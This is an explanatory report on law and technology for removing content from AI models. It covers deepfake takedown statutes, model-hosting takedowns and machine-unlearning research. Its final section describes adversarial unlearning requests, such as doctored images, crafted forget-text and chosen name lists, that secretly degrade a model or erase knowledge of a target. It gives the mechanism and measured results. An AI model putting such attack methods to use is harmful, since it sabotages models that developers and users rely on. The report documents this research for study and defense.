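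These complaints can show where platforms remove too little, but not where they remove too much. The performer whose videos disappeared has no violation to report, since the site that deleted them complied with the law. The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish the requests they receive, as a few companies do voluntarily through Lumen. False requests could become common without appearing in the FTC's records, so its complaint totals can't show whether the Act's lack of safeguards is a serious problem.

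The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It alleged that the companies gave victims no way to request the removal of images on their platforms, but noted in the template letter that it hadn't formally determined that any company had broken the law.

The allegation is narrower than it sounds, because a nudify company could comply with this part of the law by adding a request form and deleting the images people report, while its tool kept making new ones. The removal duty covers an image "published on the covered platform", but not a model that could produce it.

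The same limit applies to sites that host models. A "covered platform" is one that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, or that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images. An article in the National Law Review suggests the definition may include some gaming and cloud computing businesses as well as social media. If a model-sharing site is covered, a victim could make it delete a sample picture from a model's page, but she couldn't use the Act to remove the model.

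### Which models the NO FAKES Act would reach

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes the NO FAKES Act as a bill to make platforms remove unlicensed deepfakes. The bill would also cover some tools that make them. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the text the committee reported in June, gives every person a property right in their own voice and visual likeness. The right passes to the person's heirs for ten years after death, and they can renew it for up to 70 years if they keep using it commercially.

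The bill calls an imitation a "digital replica" if it is newly created by computer, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. Publishing one without permission would violate the right. The bill excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

Distributing a "product or service" would also violate the right if it is primarily designed to produce unauthorized replicas of a specifically identified person, has little other commercial use, or is promoted for that purpose. The supplier of any other tool wouldn't be liable for the replicas that people make with it.

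This distinction matters a great deal for image models. People often use photographs of one person to train a small add-on file that lets a general-purpose model draw that person in any scene. The add-on is mainly useful for depicting that person, while the general model can draw millions of things.

| Tool | Would a notice against the tool itself be valid? |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose image generator | No, unless someone promotes it for copying a named person |
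| An add-on trained to draw one actress without her permission | Yes |
| An app that undresses anyone in an uploaded photograph | Probably not, because it isn't designed around a particular person |

The bill therefore protects general-purpose generators from a complaint like Senator Blackburn's, which led Google to withdraw a whole model from one of its sites. But it probably also protects nudify apps, which can harm far more people than an add-on for one actress. Victims would still have to pursue the images one at a time.

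A model made for satire is harder to classify. Suppose a comedy group trains an add-on to imitate a president. The group's videos might qualify as parody, but a host can't tell from the file what people will make with it. The product clause covers replicas made without the authorization of the person, the right holder "or the law". It isn't clear whether the parody exclusion counts as authorization by law, so a cautious host would remove the file.

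### How the bill differs from section 512

The procedure would look familiar to a host that handles copyright notices, but several of the details are different.

| | Section 512 | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's oath | Swears to having authority to act for the owner | Swears to this only when acting for someone else |
| Later uploads of the same file | The owner sends a new notice | Sites for user uploads must remove exact matches |
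| Counter-notice | Signed under penalty of perjury | Also needs a handwritten signature that a notary witnesses in person |
| Restoration after a counter-notice | Within 10 to 14 business days | Optional, and after at least 14 days |
| False notice | Damages and legal fees, if the sender knew it was false | At least $25,000, including for senders who didn't consider the issues in good faith |
| Damages a host risks by refusing a valid notice | $750 to $150,000 per work | Usually $25,000 per work or product, but up to $750,000 for a host that made no good-faith effort to comply with the procedure |

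The penalty for false notices is the best of these changes. A blogger who loses a $200 post to a false copyright notice has little reason to sue for $200, but under the bill she could claim $25,000. Careless companies would also be at risk, because failing to consider in good faith whether the material is an unauthorized replica, or whether an exclusion applies, would count as a knowing misrepresentation. If an agent sent 10,000 notices without looking at them and 4.2% were wrong, as in Urban and colleagues' sample, it could owe $10.5 million if every target sued and won.

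Someone who sends a takedown notice after briefly considering parody and sincerely rejecting it would probably still not be held liable, as under *Lenz v. Universal*. A sender who can't be found would probably not be held liable either.

The same $25,000 penalty applies to counter-notices, where it could do harm. If the blogger saw a 1% chance of owing it, the expected cost would be $250, more than her post is worth. She would also have to visit a notary, in addition to meeting all the requirements of a DMCA counter-notice, while the complainant could have signed the original notice electronically at home. It would make more sense to require the stronger proof of identity from the complainant, whose word is enough to get something removed.

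Even a perfect counter-notice might not get her post back, because the bill protects a host whether or not it restores the material after the waiting period. A host with a $5 file would save work by ignoring the counter-notice.

The bill gives hosts one reason to refuse weak notices. If a host has named an agent to receive notices and reasonably believes that the material isn't a digital replica, it owes only actual damages if it is wrong. Suppose a singer complains about a recording by a human impersonator. If the actual damages are $300 and the host has a 1% chance of losing, keeping the recording has an expected cost of $3, so a host that values it at $5 would keep it. If the damages were $25,000, the expected cost would be $250. The protection would be worth less if the host also had to pay the singer's legal fees, as a losing defendant normally would under the bill.

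But the protection covers only a host's judgment about whether something is a replica. A host gets no reduction for reasonably deciding that a fake video is satire or, it seems, that a model is a general-purpose tool. So a host that gets a notice about a model has the usual incentive to remove it, even though the model may have many more lawful uses than a single video.

The rule on matching copies has a similar gap. After a valid notice, sites that host user uploads must remove later copies that match the replica's "digital fingerprint", a code calculated from the file. The bill allows only methods that are almost certain not to confuse two files, which should prevent mistakes like Sora's filter blocking Dracula. But a match shows only that two files are the same, so sites would also have to remove a fake video that a journalist uploaded to debunk it. The duty covers "works" containing replicas,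 not products, so if someone uploads a banned model again, the person it imitates has to send another notice.

Complainants could also identify uploaders easily, because a court clerk would issue a subpoena for an uploader's identity based on a notice and a sworn statement of purpose. In Canada, a film company seeking someone's identity must first persuade a judge that it has a plausible claim.

### Arguments over the bill

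When the senators introduced the revised NO FAKES Act in May 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that AI shouldn't give scammers and online predators "a free pass" to exploit people's voices and faces (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Blackburn's office, 2026). The law firm Manatt thought the new counter-notice and wider free speech protections might give this version the best chance yet of passing (*Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18 (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, Blackburn's office, 2026).

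The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. In *Tell Congress*, EFF's Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The bill's text supports part of this criticism. The right it creates covers harmless imitations as well as scams and harassment, and heirs can sell that right, which has little to do with privacy. A law limited to fraud, harassment and sexual images would give hosts fewer difficult decisions about satire.

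But a narrower law would leave some people without a remedy. A voice actor whose clients replace her with an imitation may lose her income without anyone deceiving or harassing her. The sponsors have a good case for giving her a claim against the company that made the imitation. Her need for a fast takedown procedure is less clear, because she could sue that company for lost earnings.

On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he raised free speech concerns, including whether the bill could affect the AI-generated images that President Trump shares or satire from sites like The Onion. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, replied that the bill was "the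 most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

The bill explicitly excludes satire, so The Onion would have a strong defense in court. But before any case reaches court, a host has to decide whether a notice about a satirical video is valid, and it risks $25,000 if it is wrong. The sponsors could reduce that risk by extending the reasonable-belief protection to the exclusions. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

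### Model takedowns at GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai

Sites that host models already receive copyright notices and other complaints. GitHub, where programmers share code and sometimes models, publishes the copyright notices it receives. If a complaint concerns only part of a project, GitHub usually gives the owner about one business day to remove that part before disabling the whole project.

This works well for code, because a programmer can delete one copied file and keep the rest. A model has no such part to delete, and its owner probably couldn't retrain it in a day, so the host can only leave the whole model up or remove it.

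In March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, Meta used GitHub's takedown procedure against a project that helped people download the leaked files. Removing the project made the files slightly harder to get, but people were already sharing them directly through BitTorrent. It isn't settled whether weights have any copyright protection, since a computer calculates them. But a host gains nothing by challenging a doubtful claim, so such a claim can be enough to get a model removed.

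Hugging Face is the best-known site for sharing models and datasets. In 2023 it withdrew access to Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated books, over reported copyright infringement. A dataset is closer than a model to what section 512 was designed for, because it contains identifiable copies, and its owner can delete one book and keep the others. But withdrawing Books3 did not change the models that developers had already trained on it.

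Hugging Face has also removed a model because of its behavior. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a racist message board and uploaded it under the name GPT-4chan. After AI researchers objected, the site first restricted access and then disabled downloads. It had good reason to worry about a model that produced hate speech, but people who build hate speech detectors could have used the model to generate test cases, and they lost access too. Hugging Face could have preserved that use by restricting the model to researchers who explained their purpose, though someone there would have had to check their applications.

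Civitai, a site for sharing image models, once allowed add-ons that imitated real people. It banned sexual images of those people and removed an add-on if the person it imitated asked. This put the burden on the people depicted, who first had to discover that the add-on existed. In May 2025 Civitai barred all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies.

Payment companies affect a host's decision about what to remove because they can threaten its whole business, while a copyright owner threatens damages for one work. For Civitai, keeping even popular add-ons wasn't worth losing the ability to take payments. The ban protected many people who had never complained, most of whom probably didn't know they needed protection. It also removed add-ons with lawful uses, such as political satire, and their makers couldn't file a counter-notice to contest a change in the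 site's rules.

In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the add-ons to Hugging Face. If the NO FAKES Act had been in force, each person depicted could have sent Hugging Face a notice, but would have had to find the new copy first. An uploader can make that difficult by leaving the person's name out of the title.

### Copies that no host can recall

A host that removes a model stops new downloads from its own site, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers, which work without an internet connection. Suppose 2,000 people download an add-on before the host removes it. Any of them can upload it to another site, so the removal lasts only if none of them does or if other hosts keep removing it.

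Fingerprints would help less with models than with videos, even if the bill required them. The simplest kind, a cryptographic hash, changes completely when someone changes a single number in the file. Users routinely change far more than that for innocent reasons, as when they reduce the precision of the weights to fit a model on a cheaper computer or merge an add-on into a larger model. The result may draw the same actress just as well without matching the original file.

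A host could instead run each suspicious model and look at its output. This would catch altered copies, but only if the host guessed the right prompt. An add-on often responds to a code word that its maker chose, so a tester who typed the actress's name might see nothing unusual. Testing thousands of models against every person who has complained would also take a lot of computing power.

Removing an add-on from a popular gallery still prevents some harm. Many people who would have clicked on it there won't search obscure sites for it, including some who would have used it to harass a classmate. A takedown makes more sense for an add-on whose main use is harmful than for a general model with a rare harmful use. Removing the general model would take away many lawful uses, while the people most determined to misuse it could keep their copies.

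### What a small host would pay

Neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the NO FAKES Act has a small-company exemption like the one in the Digital Services Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act explicitly lets the FTC enforce it against nonprofits. The NO FAKES Act would exempt nonprofit libraries and archives that meet certain conditions, and accredited nonprofit colleges acting without a commercial purpose, but not a hobbyist's model-sharing site.

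For a small host, the 48-hour deadline matters more than the number of requests. A request that arrives on Friday evening must be handled by Sunday evening, so someone has to check the inbox at weekends. Paying $30 for an hour's work on each weekend day would cost $3,120 a year, even if no requests came. Volunteers could do it for free, but if they missed one weekend, the site could face a penalty of $53,088.

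The NO FAKES Act would also require sites to name an agent and match fingerprints. A site could meet the matching requirement by calculating a hash for each new upload, which takes little computation, because the bill lets it choose the method. The greater risk is that the site's operator doesn't know about the law. If an upload site doesn't register an agent within 90 days, the bill presumes that it made no good-faith effort to comply, and the damages for one model rise from $25,000 to $750,000. A complainant would still have to show that the site had received a valid notice or willfully avoided one. A hobbyist running a site could miss the registration requirement, since many US colleges failed to claim the DMCA's safe harbor and presumably had better legal advice.

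A small site would also have to judge whether each disputed model is "primarily designed" to imitate someone. A lawyer might charge several hundred dollars for an opinion on one file that earns the site nothing. The site could avoid the question by banning every model that depicts a real person, as Civitai did. That would exclude a singer's licensed model of her own voice, unless the site checked her license.

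## Experiments on removing content from a trained model

A developer that runs its own chatbot can respond to a complaint by keeping the model in service and trying to remove only the content at issue, rather than leaving the model unchanged or taking it down. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much copying this stops, what else the model loses and whether the content stays removed.

### The first takedown benchmark

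Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, ran the first direct test. They further trained a small version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on CNN articles to make it memorize them. They put some of the articles on a blocklist, as if the owner had sent a notice. Then they gave the model the opening of each blocklisted article and compared its continuation with the original, using eight measures of copying that ranged from matching words to similar meaning.

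A good takedown also had to preserve the model's knowledge of facts, because copyright doesn't cover them. CNN can object if a chatbot recites its report of Steve Jobs's death, but not if the chatbot says he died at 56. So the researchers asked the model about facts from articles both on and off the blocklist.

Four of the eight methods leave the model's weights unchanged. One instructs the model not to reproduce copyrighted text, and another adds random noise to the model's choice of words. MemFree checks each word before the model outputs it, and switches to the model's next choice if the word would complete a phrase on the blocklist. R-CAD looks up the blocklisted text and makes the model less likely to output the words in it.

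The other four methods are forms of unlearning, which train the model further. Gradient ascent only makes the blocklisted text less likely. Gradient difference and KL minimization are also meant to preserve the model's behavior on other text. Preference optimization teaches the model to answer "I don't know".

| Method | Score against copying | Facts in blocklisted articles | Facts in other articles | Speed |
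|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 1.00 |
| Instruction | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 (5.7 when active) | 40.6 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.00 |
| KL minimization | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimization | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 1.00 |

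The score against copying is the percentage chance that a method copies less than another method picked at random. It ranks the methods but doesn't measure how often the model still copied. The scores for facts, out of 100, measure how many words the model's answers share with the correct answers.

Preference optimization did best at preventing copying, but it lowered the model's score on articles outside the blocklist by 39%. Gradient difference lowered that score by 60%. It also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test with four choices per question from 35.3% to 15.8%, which is worse than guessing. If a newspaper had sent the notice, readers asking about other newspapers' stories would have got worse answers too.

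The instruction did well for something that takes a minute to write, though it sometimes failed completely. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model the articles to read, as happens when a chatbot searches the web. The instruction raised the small model's score from 25.4 to 59.1, but raised that of a model ten times larger only from 15.9 to 28.4.

MemFree preserved most of the facts, but it detects only exact matches. When it rejected a word, the model often substituted a misspelling or the same word with an extra space, so the output was still a near copy.

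These results are now mostly of historical interest. Wei and colleagues tested takedowns on a damaged model, because their method of making it memorize articles had already cut its general knowledge score from 48.2% to 35.3%. They also left out two of the newest unlearning methods at the time.

Later methods are more precise. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the best method removed a set of facts with almost no loss of general quality. The model's answers won 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) instead changes how a model picks its words, which provably reduces copyright risk for any language model.

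But *Unlearning That Lasts* counts the loss of facts as a success, whereas Wei and colleagues counted it as damage. Both approaches are reasonable, because complainants want different things. A novelist wants a chatbot to stop reciting her book but has no right to stop it from describing the plot. A man who wants his old bankruptcy forgotten is asking the developer to remove the fact itself, not just a particular wording of it.

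Tests can also make a removal look more complete than it is. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that a model can pass a test on the removed text and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction.

Whether removed content reappears also depends on chance. Wei and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely next word, but chatbots usually pick among likely words at random. *Leak@k* (2025) is about unlearned content that reappears under this random choice. If a removed passage has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, a single test will probably miss it, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 users asking the same question will see it.

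### Why removal and suppression are different

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people often call unlearning. Removal means that certain data no longer influence the model's weights. The surest way to achieve it is to train a new model without those data. Suppression makes the model or the service around it less likely to produce certain outputs. Most unlearning methods for chatbots and image generators aim at suppression.

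A filter can stop a chatbot from printing a song's lyrics without removing them from its weights. This may be enough for a songwriter who only cares about what users see, but it wouldn't satisfy a law that requires the data to be deleted, or a court that shares the Munich court's view of weights.

Removal doesn't imply suppression either, because models generalize. Suppose a developer deletes every document containing a certain phone number and retrains the model. The new model has still seen many other phone numbers and might produce the deleted one by combining digits in a familiar pattern. Bogen and colleagues also discuss an image generator whose training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw him, though he appeared only in people's personal photographs.

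The developer would also have to decide which data to delete. To stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, the developer could remove every copyrighted picture of the character, but photos of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes would remain. If the developer removed everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue, the model would also lose much that has nothing to do with Spider-Man.

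When a model invents a false accusation, there may be no source document to delete. No document says that Brian Hood went to prison for bribery, so training a new model without the source isn't an option, and he needed the claim suppressed instead.

A user's prompt can also reintroduce information that the developer removed. Bogen and colleagues describe a man whose records a developer has removed by retraining the model. If a user types in his address and other details, the model may combine them with what it learned in training about similar people and correctly guess that he has a particular illness. Other researchers use the term "ununlearning" for cases where a prompt reintroduces removed knowledge and the model then acts as if it had never lost it.

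Web search has the same effect without any effort from the user. A chatbot that finds an article online before answering can copy from the page even if the article has been removed from its weights. Wei and colleagues therefore tested unlearning only on memorized articles. A newspaper whose article is still on the web would need a filter, or a rule that keeps the chatbot from quoting pages at length.

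A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognize him, so its developer probably trained it on pictures of him. Even if the image generator contained no information about Spider-Man, the company's system as a whole still would. A removal request should therefore state whether it concerns the training data, the weights or the outputs, since a company could fully comply with one kind of request without meeting the others.

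### Where the damage comes from

Unlearning damages other knowledge because the same weights serve many purposes. This is fairly easy to see in the mathematics of gradient difference, one of the methods in the benchmark.

Training a language model means reducing its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *q*, the loss for that word is −ln *q*. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and 1% gives about 4.6. A memorized passage has a very low loss, because the model is nearly certain of every word.

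To unlearn a passage, the developer puts it in a "forget set" and collects other texts in a "retain set". Let *F* be the average loss on the forget set and *R* the average loss on the retain set. The developer then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

*R* − *F*

Making *F* larger makes the target passage less likely, and keeping *R* small preserves the rest. However, *F* has no upper limit. When each correct word has a probability of 1%, the model can no longer recite the passage, but the formula still rewards lowering that probability to one in a million, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Wei and colleagues found that most unlearning methods were very sensitive to such settings.

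The other problem concerns texts in neither set. Suppose the forget set contains CNN's article on Steve Jobs, and consider an encyclopedia entry about him that the developer didn't think to include in the retain set. For any text, there is a direction in which changing the weights raises its loss fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient. Let *f*, *r* and *k* be the gradients for the forget set, the retain set and the encyclopedia entry. Each small training step moves the weights by *s* × (*f* − *r*), where *s* is the step size. The loss on the encyclopedia entry then changes by about

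*s* × (*k*·*f* − *k*·*r*)

The product *k*·*f* is large when the entry and the article depend on the same weights in the same way. They probably do, since both are about Jobs and Apple. So forgetting the article makes the model worse on the entry whenever the entry has more in common with the article than with the retained texts.

In an invented example, *k*·*f* is 0.6, *k*·*r* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.1, so each step adds 0.05 to the entry's loss. If the values stayed the same for 20 steps, the loss would rise by 1, and the model would give the entry's words only about 37% of their former probability. The developer never asked for this drop and wouldn't notice it by testing the two sets.

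Adding the encyclopedia entry to the retain set would help, but the developer would have to guess in advance what is close to the target. The retain set also gives little protection at first. The model already predicts those texts well, so *r* is small, and the formula begins to counteract damage only after some has occurred.

### One request after another

The small damage from each removal adds up over repeated requests. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), removing one item by gradient ascent barely affected an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but after only 25 consecutive requests, the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep had dropped sharply.

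*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, says that each request often reduces a model's usefulness by much more than 3%. Even if each loss were only 3%, a model would keep 54% of its usefulness after 20 requests and 5% after 100.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared a series of removals from one model with the same removals each made from a fresh copy. The series did more damage for a similar amount of forgetting, and the gap grew as more removals were made.

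Real removal requests often overlap. By the time a developer removes the tenth article about a celebrity, the first nine removals have already weakened the model's memory of much of its content. Applying the full removal procedure again changes the model more than necessary. Several people complaining about the same story on one person's behalf could therefore harm the model more than ten people with unrelated complaints.

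Repairs can also undo earlier removals. Suppose a developer removed a song last month and is removing a poem today. Today's retain set may contain other songs, and training on them can make last month's song more likely again. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) addresses this by dropping the part of each proposed weight change that would interfere with earlier removals. This preserved more usefulness than standard methods without weakening the forgetting. In the same experiments, two earlier methods designed for repeated requests, including the one from the study of serial removals, failed to maintain both usefulness and forgetting as requests accumulated.

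The field is making progress, but it is still far from handling as many removal requests as search engines do. Most studies also use models with 7 or 8 billion weights, according to *SoK*, so their results may not hold for the much larger models behind popular chatbots. Larger models might have more room to separate one fact from another, but somebody would have to test that.

A developer could avoid much of the problem by collecting requests and removing all the requested content at once, say every three months. The people who complained would then have to wait, so the developer would need a filter in the meantime.

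### Removed content that comes back

Developers keep training their models to add skills or update them, and customers often train them further for their own purposes. Either kind of training can restore content the developer removed.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods to a small Llama model, then trained it again on 10% or 30% of the forgotten examples. The model also recovered many of the remaining forgotten examples. In most cases, even harmless training not meant to restore the knowledge brought it back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites several more experiments in which training on data that contained none of the forgotten answers restored them.

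If training on new data can bring back an answer that the data doesn't contain, the answer must have survived in the weights. Unlearning seems to have made the answer harder to retrieve without erasing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this recovery largely to syntax. Suppose a developer removes the answers to questions like "Where does this person live?" and later trains the model on harmless questions with the same wording. The new training can restore the model's tendency to answer such questions, and with it the removed answers.

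Dangerous knowledge returns quickly too. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three methods of removing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. After 200 steps of further training, nearly all of the model's performance on the biology test had returned. The developer could restore some of the protection by reapplying the same change to the weights, which takes little compute, but this wouldn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

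The strongest methods hold up better under further training. After such training, the best model in *Unlearning That Lasts* answered 3% of the questions about removed facts. In a harder test, the researchers retrained it on two of the five removed topics and asked about the other three. It answered 5% correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also report methods that slow the return of removed content. The best version in *Spectral Unlearning* stayed close to a model never trained on the removed data, even after the researchers retrained it on a tenth of that data.

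Leaving material out of training has generally been more reliable than removing it afterward. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a model that had unlearned a subject regained it after 50 steps of further training, while a model trained on filtered data took 350. A model trained with the paper's own method, which confines the subject to a separate group of weights, also took 350. Both approaches require the developer to know what to remove before training starts, which is realistic for biological weapons but not for complaints that arrive after the model is trained.

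A developer that uses unlearning has to keep a list of past removals and retest them after each model update. It must also keep some record of the content to know what to test for, which is awkward when the request was to delete personal data.

### What each method costs

Retraining today's largest models from scratch is often prohibitively expensive, according to Bogen and colleagues. A developer could save up requests and retrain once for all of them, but would still have to repeat most of the original work.

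Unlearning takes far less computation than training a new model. Suppose a developer spent $50 million to train a model on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). To unlearn a novel, it might process 10 million tokens, counting the retain set and several passes over the book. At the same cost per token, that is $50. If the developer tried 50 combinations of settings to limit the damage, it would spend $2,500, plus the staff time to test the results. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the damage to the model matters more than the computing bill for a single request, and that 20,000 separate requests at $2,500 each would cost as much as training a new model.

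Adding a passage to a filter's blocklist, by contrast, takes almost no work, but the filter has to check every answer for as long as the service runs. In Wei and colleagues' tests, MemFree slowed the small model by 6–8% and the larger one by only about 1%. If a company spent $100 million a year running a chatbot and its costs rose in line with the slowdown, a 1% slowdown would add about $1 million a year and a 6% slowdown about $6.4 million. R-CAD roughly halved the speed, though it switches on only when a question is close to something on the blocklist.

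Even $2,500 is a lot to spend on one person's request when adding a line to an existing filter is much cheaper. Small companies that build on someone else's model may have to use a filter, because many of them access the model through an API and can't change its weights.

Users bear most of the burden of a crude filter, but careful unlearning shifts some of it to the developer, which has to pay to search for good settings and to test whether the model has kept nearby knowledge. A rule that only required the unwanted output to stop would give developers little reason to pay for either.

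### Trimming an ability

Abilities are harder to remove than texts, because a model can acquire them from many sources. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published an unusually direct comparison of models trained with and without material related to cyberattacks. It had cut this material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights, to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, while the released model solved 81%.

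*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. It received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeded if it could run arbitrary code on the target.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

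The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. Further training without the cuts added 57 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than 10 points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from general skill at programming and at working through long problems. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in the Linux kernel already knows much of what an attacker needs to know.

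Moonshot also made the cuts only after it had trained Kimi K3. The announcement on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot might have got a lower score by filtering K3's data as well, but that would have meant retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion weights.

Still, the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and the released model scored below DeepSeek's rival open model, which solved 85.7%. Moonshot said it didn't want a free download to extend what the most capable models can do, and the result is respectable by that standard. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Deeper cuts might have made the model less useful for that work too.

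Moonshot could have shown that it complied with a regulator's order to delete its hacking material, but the 81% result would clearly have failed an order to remove the ability to hack. An order could instead set a maximum score on an agreed test, which could at least be checked. But to meet it, Moonshot might have had to cut ordinary programming tasks, and programming is one of the main reasons people use the model.

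## Experiments on harmful removal requests

In those experiments, the damage to the rest of the model was accidental. But anyone whose request gets a developer to change a model's weights could cause such damage on purpose. Researchers began testing this in 2021 on small image classifiers and had extended the tests to large language models by 2025.

### Requests that remove more than they name

In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) imagined a cloud company that runs an image classifier for the developer who trained it. The company doesn't hold the training data, so people who want their pictures forgotten have to upload them again. The researchers simulated a dishonest user who, before uploading the pictures, alters them too slightly for a person to notice.

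The main model was a small network with six pattern-detecting layers, trained on 40,000 pictures in ten categories. It recognized 87.8% of airplanes before any removal request and 81.7% after an honest request to forget 400 airplane pictures. When the request instead contained altered versions of the same 400 pictures, it recognized only about 29.5%. Accuracy across all ten categories was only about six points lower than after the honest request, so a company that checked just the average could miss how badly the model now did on airplanes.

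In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did more damage with fewer images when they attacked two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) and ResNeXt-50 (about 25 million). Requests to remove at most 100 images cut accuracy on new images to 3.6% for ResNet-18 and 0.4% for ResNeXt-50. Random guessing among ResNet-18's ten categories would have scored 10%.

Those are the worst results from many attempts by an attacker who could see the weights. But an attacker could also prepare the pictures on a similar model of their own, and ten pictures made this way cut the target's accuracy by up to 68 points.

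The formula for gradient difference helps explain why so few pictures are enough. A dishonest requester can alter the pictures to make *k*·*f* large. This term is the overlap between the forget set and other material, which an honest requester doesn't control. Huang and colleagues could also aim the damage at one category while keeping the loss elsewhere below 10%.

A harmful unlearning request is like a copyright notice that a business uses to get a rival's web page removed, except that the request doesn't mention its target. The copyright notice has to name the page, so someone can compare the page with the supposed original.

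### The same attack on language models

Some removal systems for language models ask the requester to supply the text the model should forget. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, showed that a requester can write this text so that the model associates common words with forgetting. When other users use those words in their questions, the model responds as if they had asked about the removed material. Promptfoo's *Stealthy Unlearning Degradation* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI security flaws, lists the affected models as the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral. Ren and colleagues' defense adds a term to the unlearning formula that confines the forgetting to its intended subject, which they say makes the attack much less effective.

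*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the idea to models that write out their reasoning, with requests meant to corrupt both the reasoning and the final answer.

A developer could also stop accepting text from requesters. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes a system in which the requester only names a person or thing, and software works out what information the model contains about it and how much to remove. This should stop attacks that depend on doctored text.

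A removal request can be harmful even if it contains only a list of names. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. A language model stores more facts than it has separate places for, so its internal representations of unrelated things can overlap. The researchers chose a target, searched for other names whose representations overlapped strongly with the target's, and asked for those names to be removed.

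They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Another language model graded the answers about each subject from 0 to 1. The worst result came from Llama, with demographic groups as the targets:

| | Before the request | After unlearning | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, which nobody asked to remove | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.781 |
| Subjects named in the request | 0.787 | 0.382 | 0.460 |
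| Unrelated subjects | 0.743 | 0.650 | 0.587 |

The models lost more knowledge of the targets than of the subjects they were supposed to forget. Scores on the targets fell by an average of 0.331 across both models, three fields of knowledge and two unlearning methods. Target scores fell by 0.052 when the request named random subjects, so an honest requester is unlikely to cause the larger drop by chance.

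A company could use such a request against a competitor. In one example, Llama could no longer say what Nintendo was and repeated the word "known". In another, it described Australia as a science fiction film. An employee reading the request would have little reason to suspect anything, because the names in it usually don't look or sound like the target, and their meanings are only moderately similar to the target's.

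The attack would be harder against a real company, however. Li and colleagues let the requester choose from 100,000 entries in a public database. A form like OpenAI's, which requires proof of identity, would limit most people to their own name. In a test on Llama, one name per target lowered the target's score by 0.117, while sixteen lowered it by 0.417. A rival would therefore need to recruit people or businesses with the right names.

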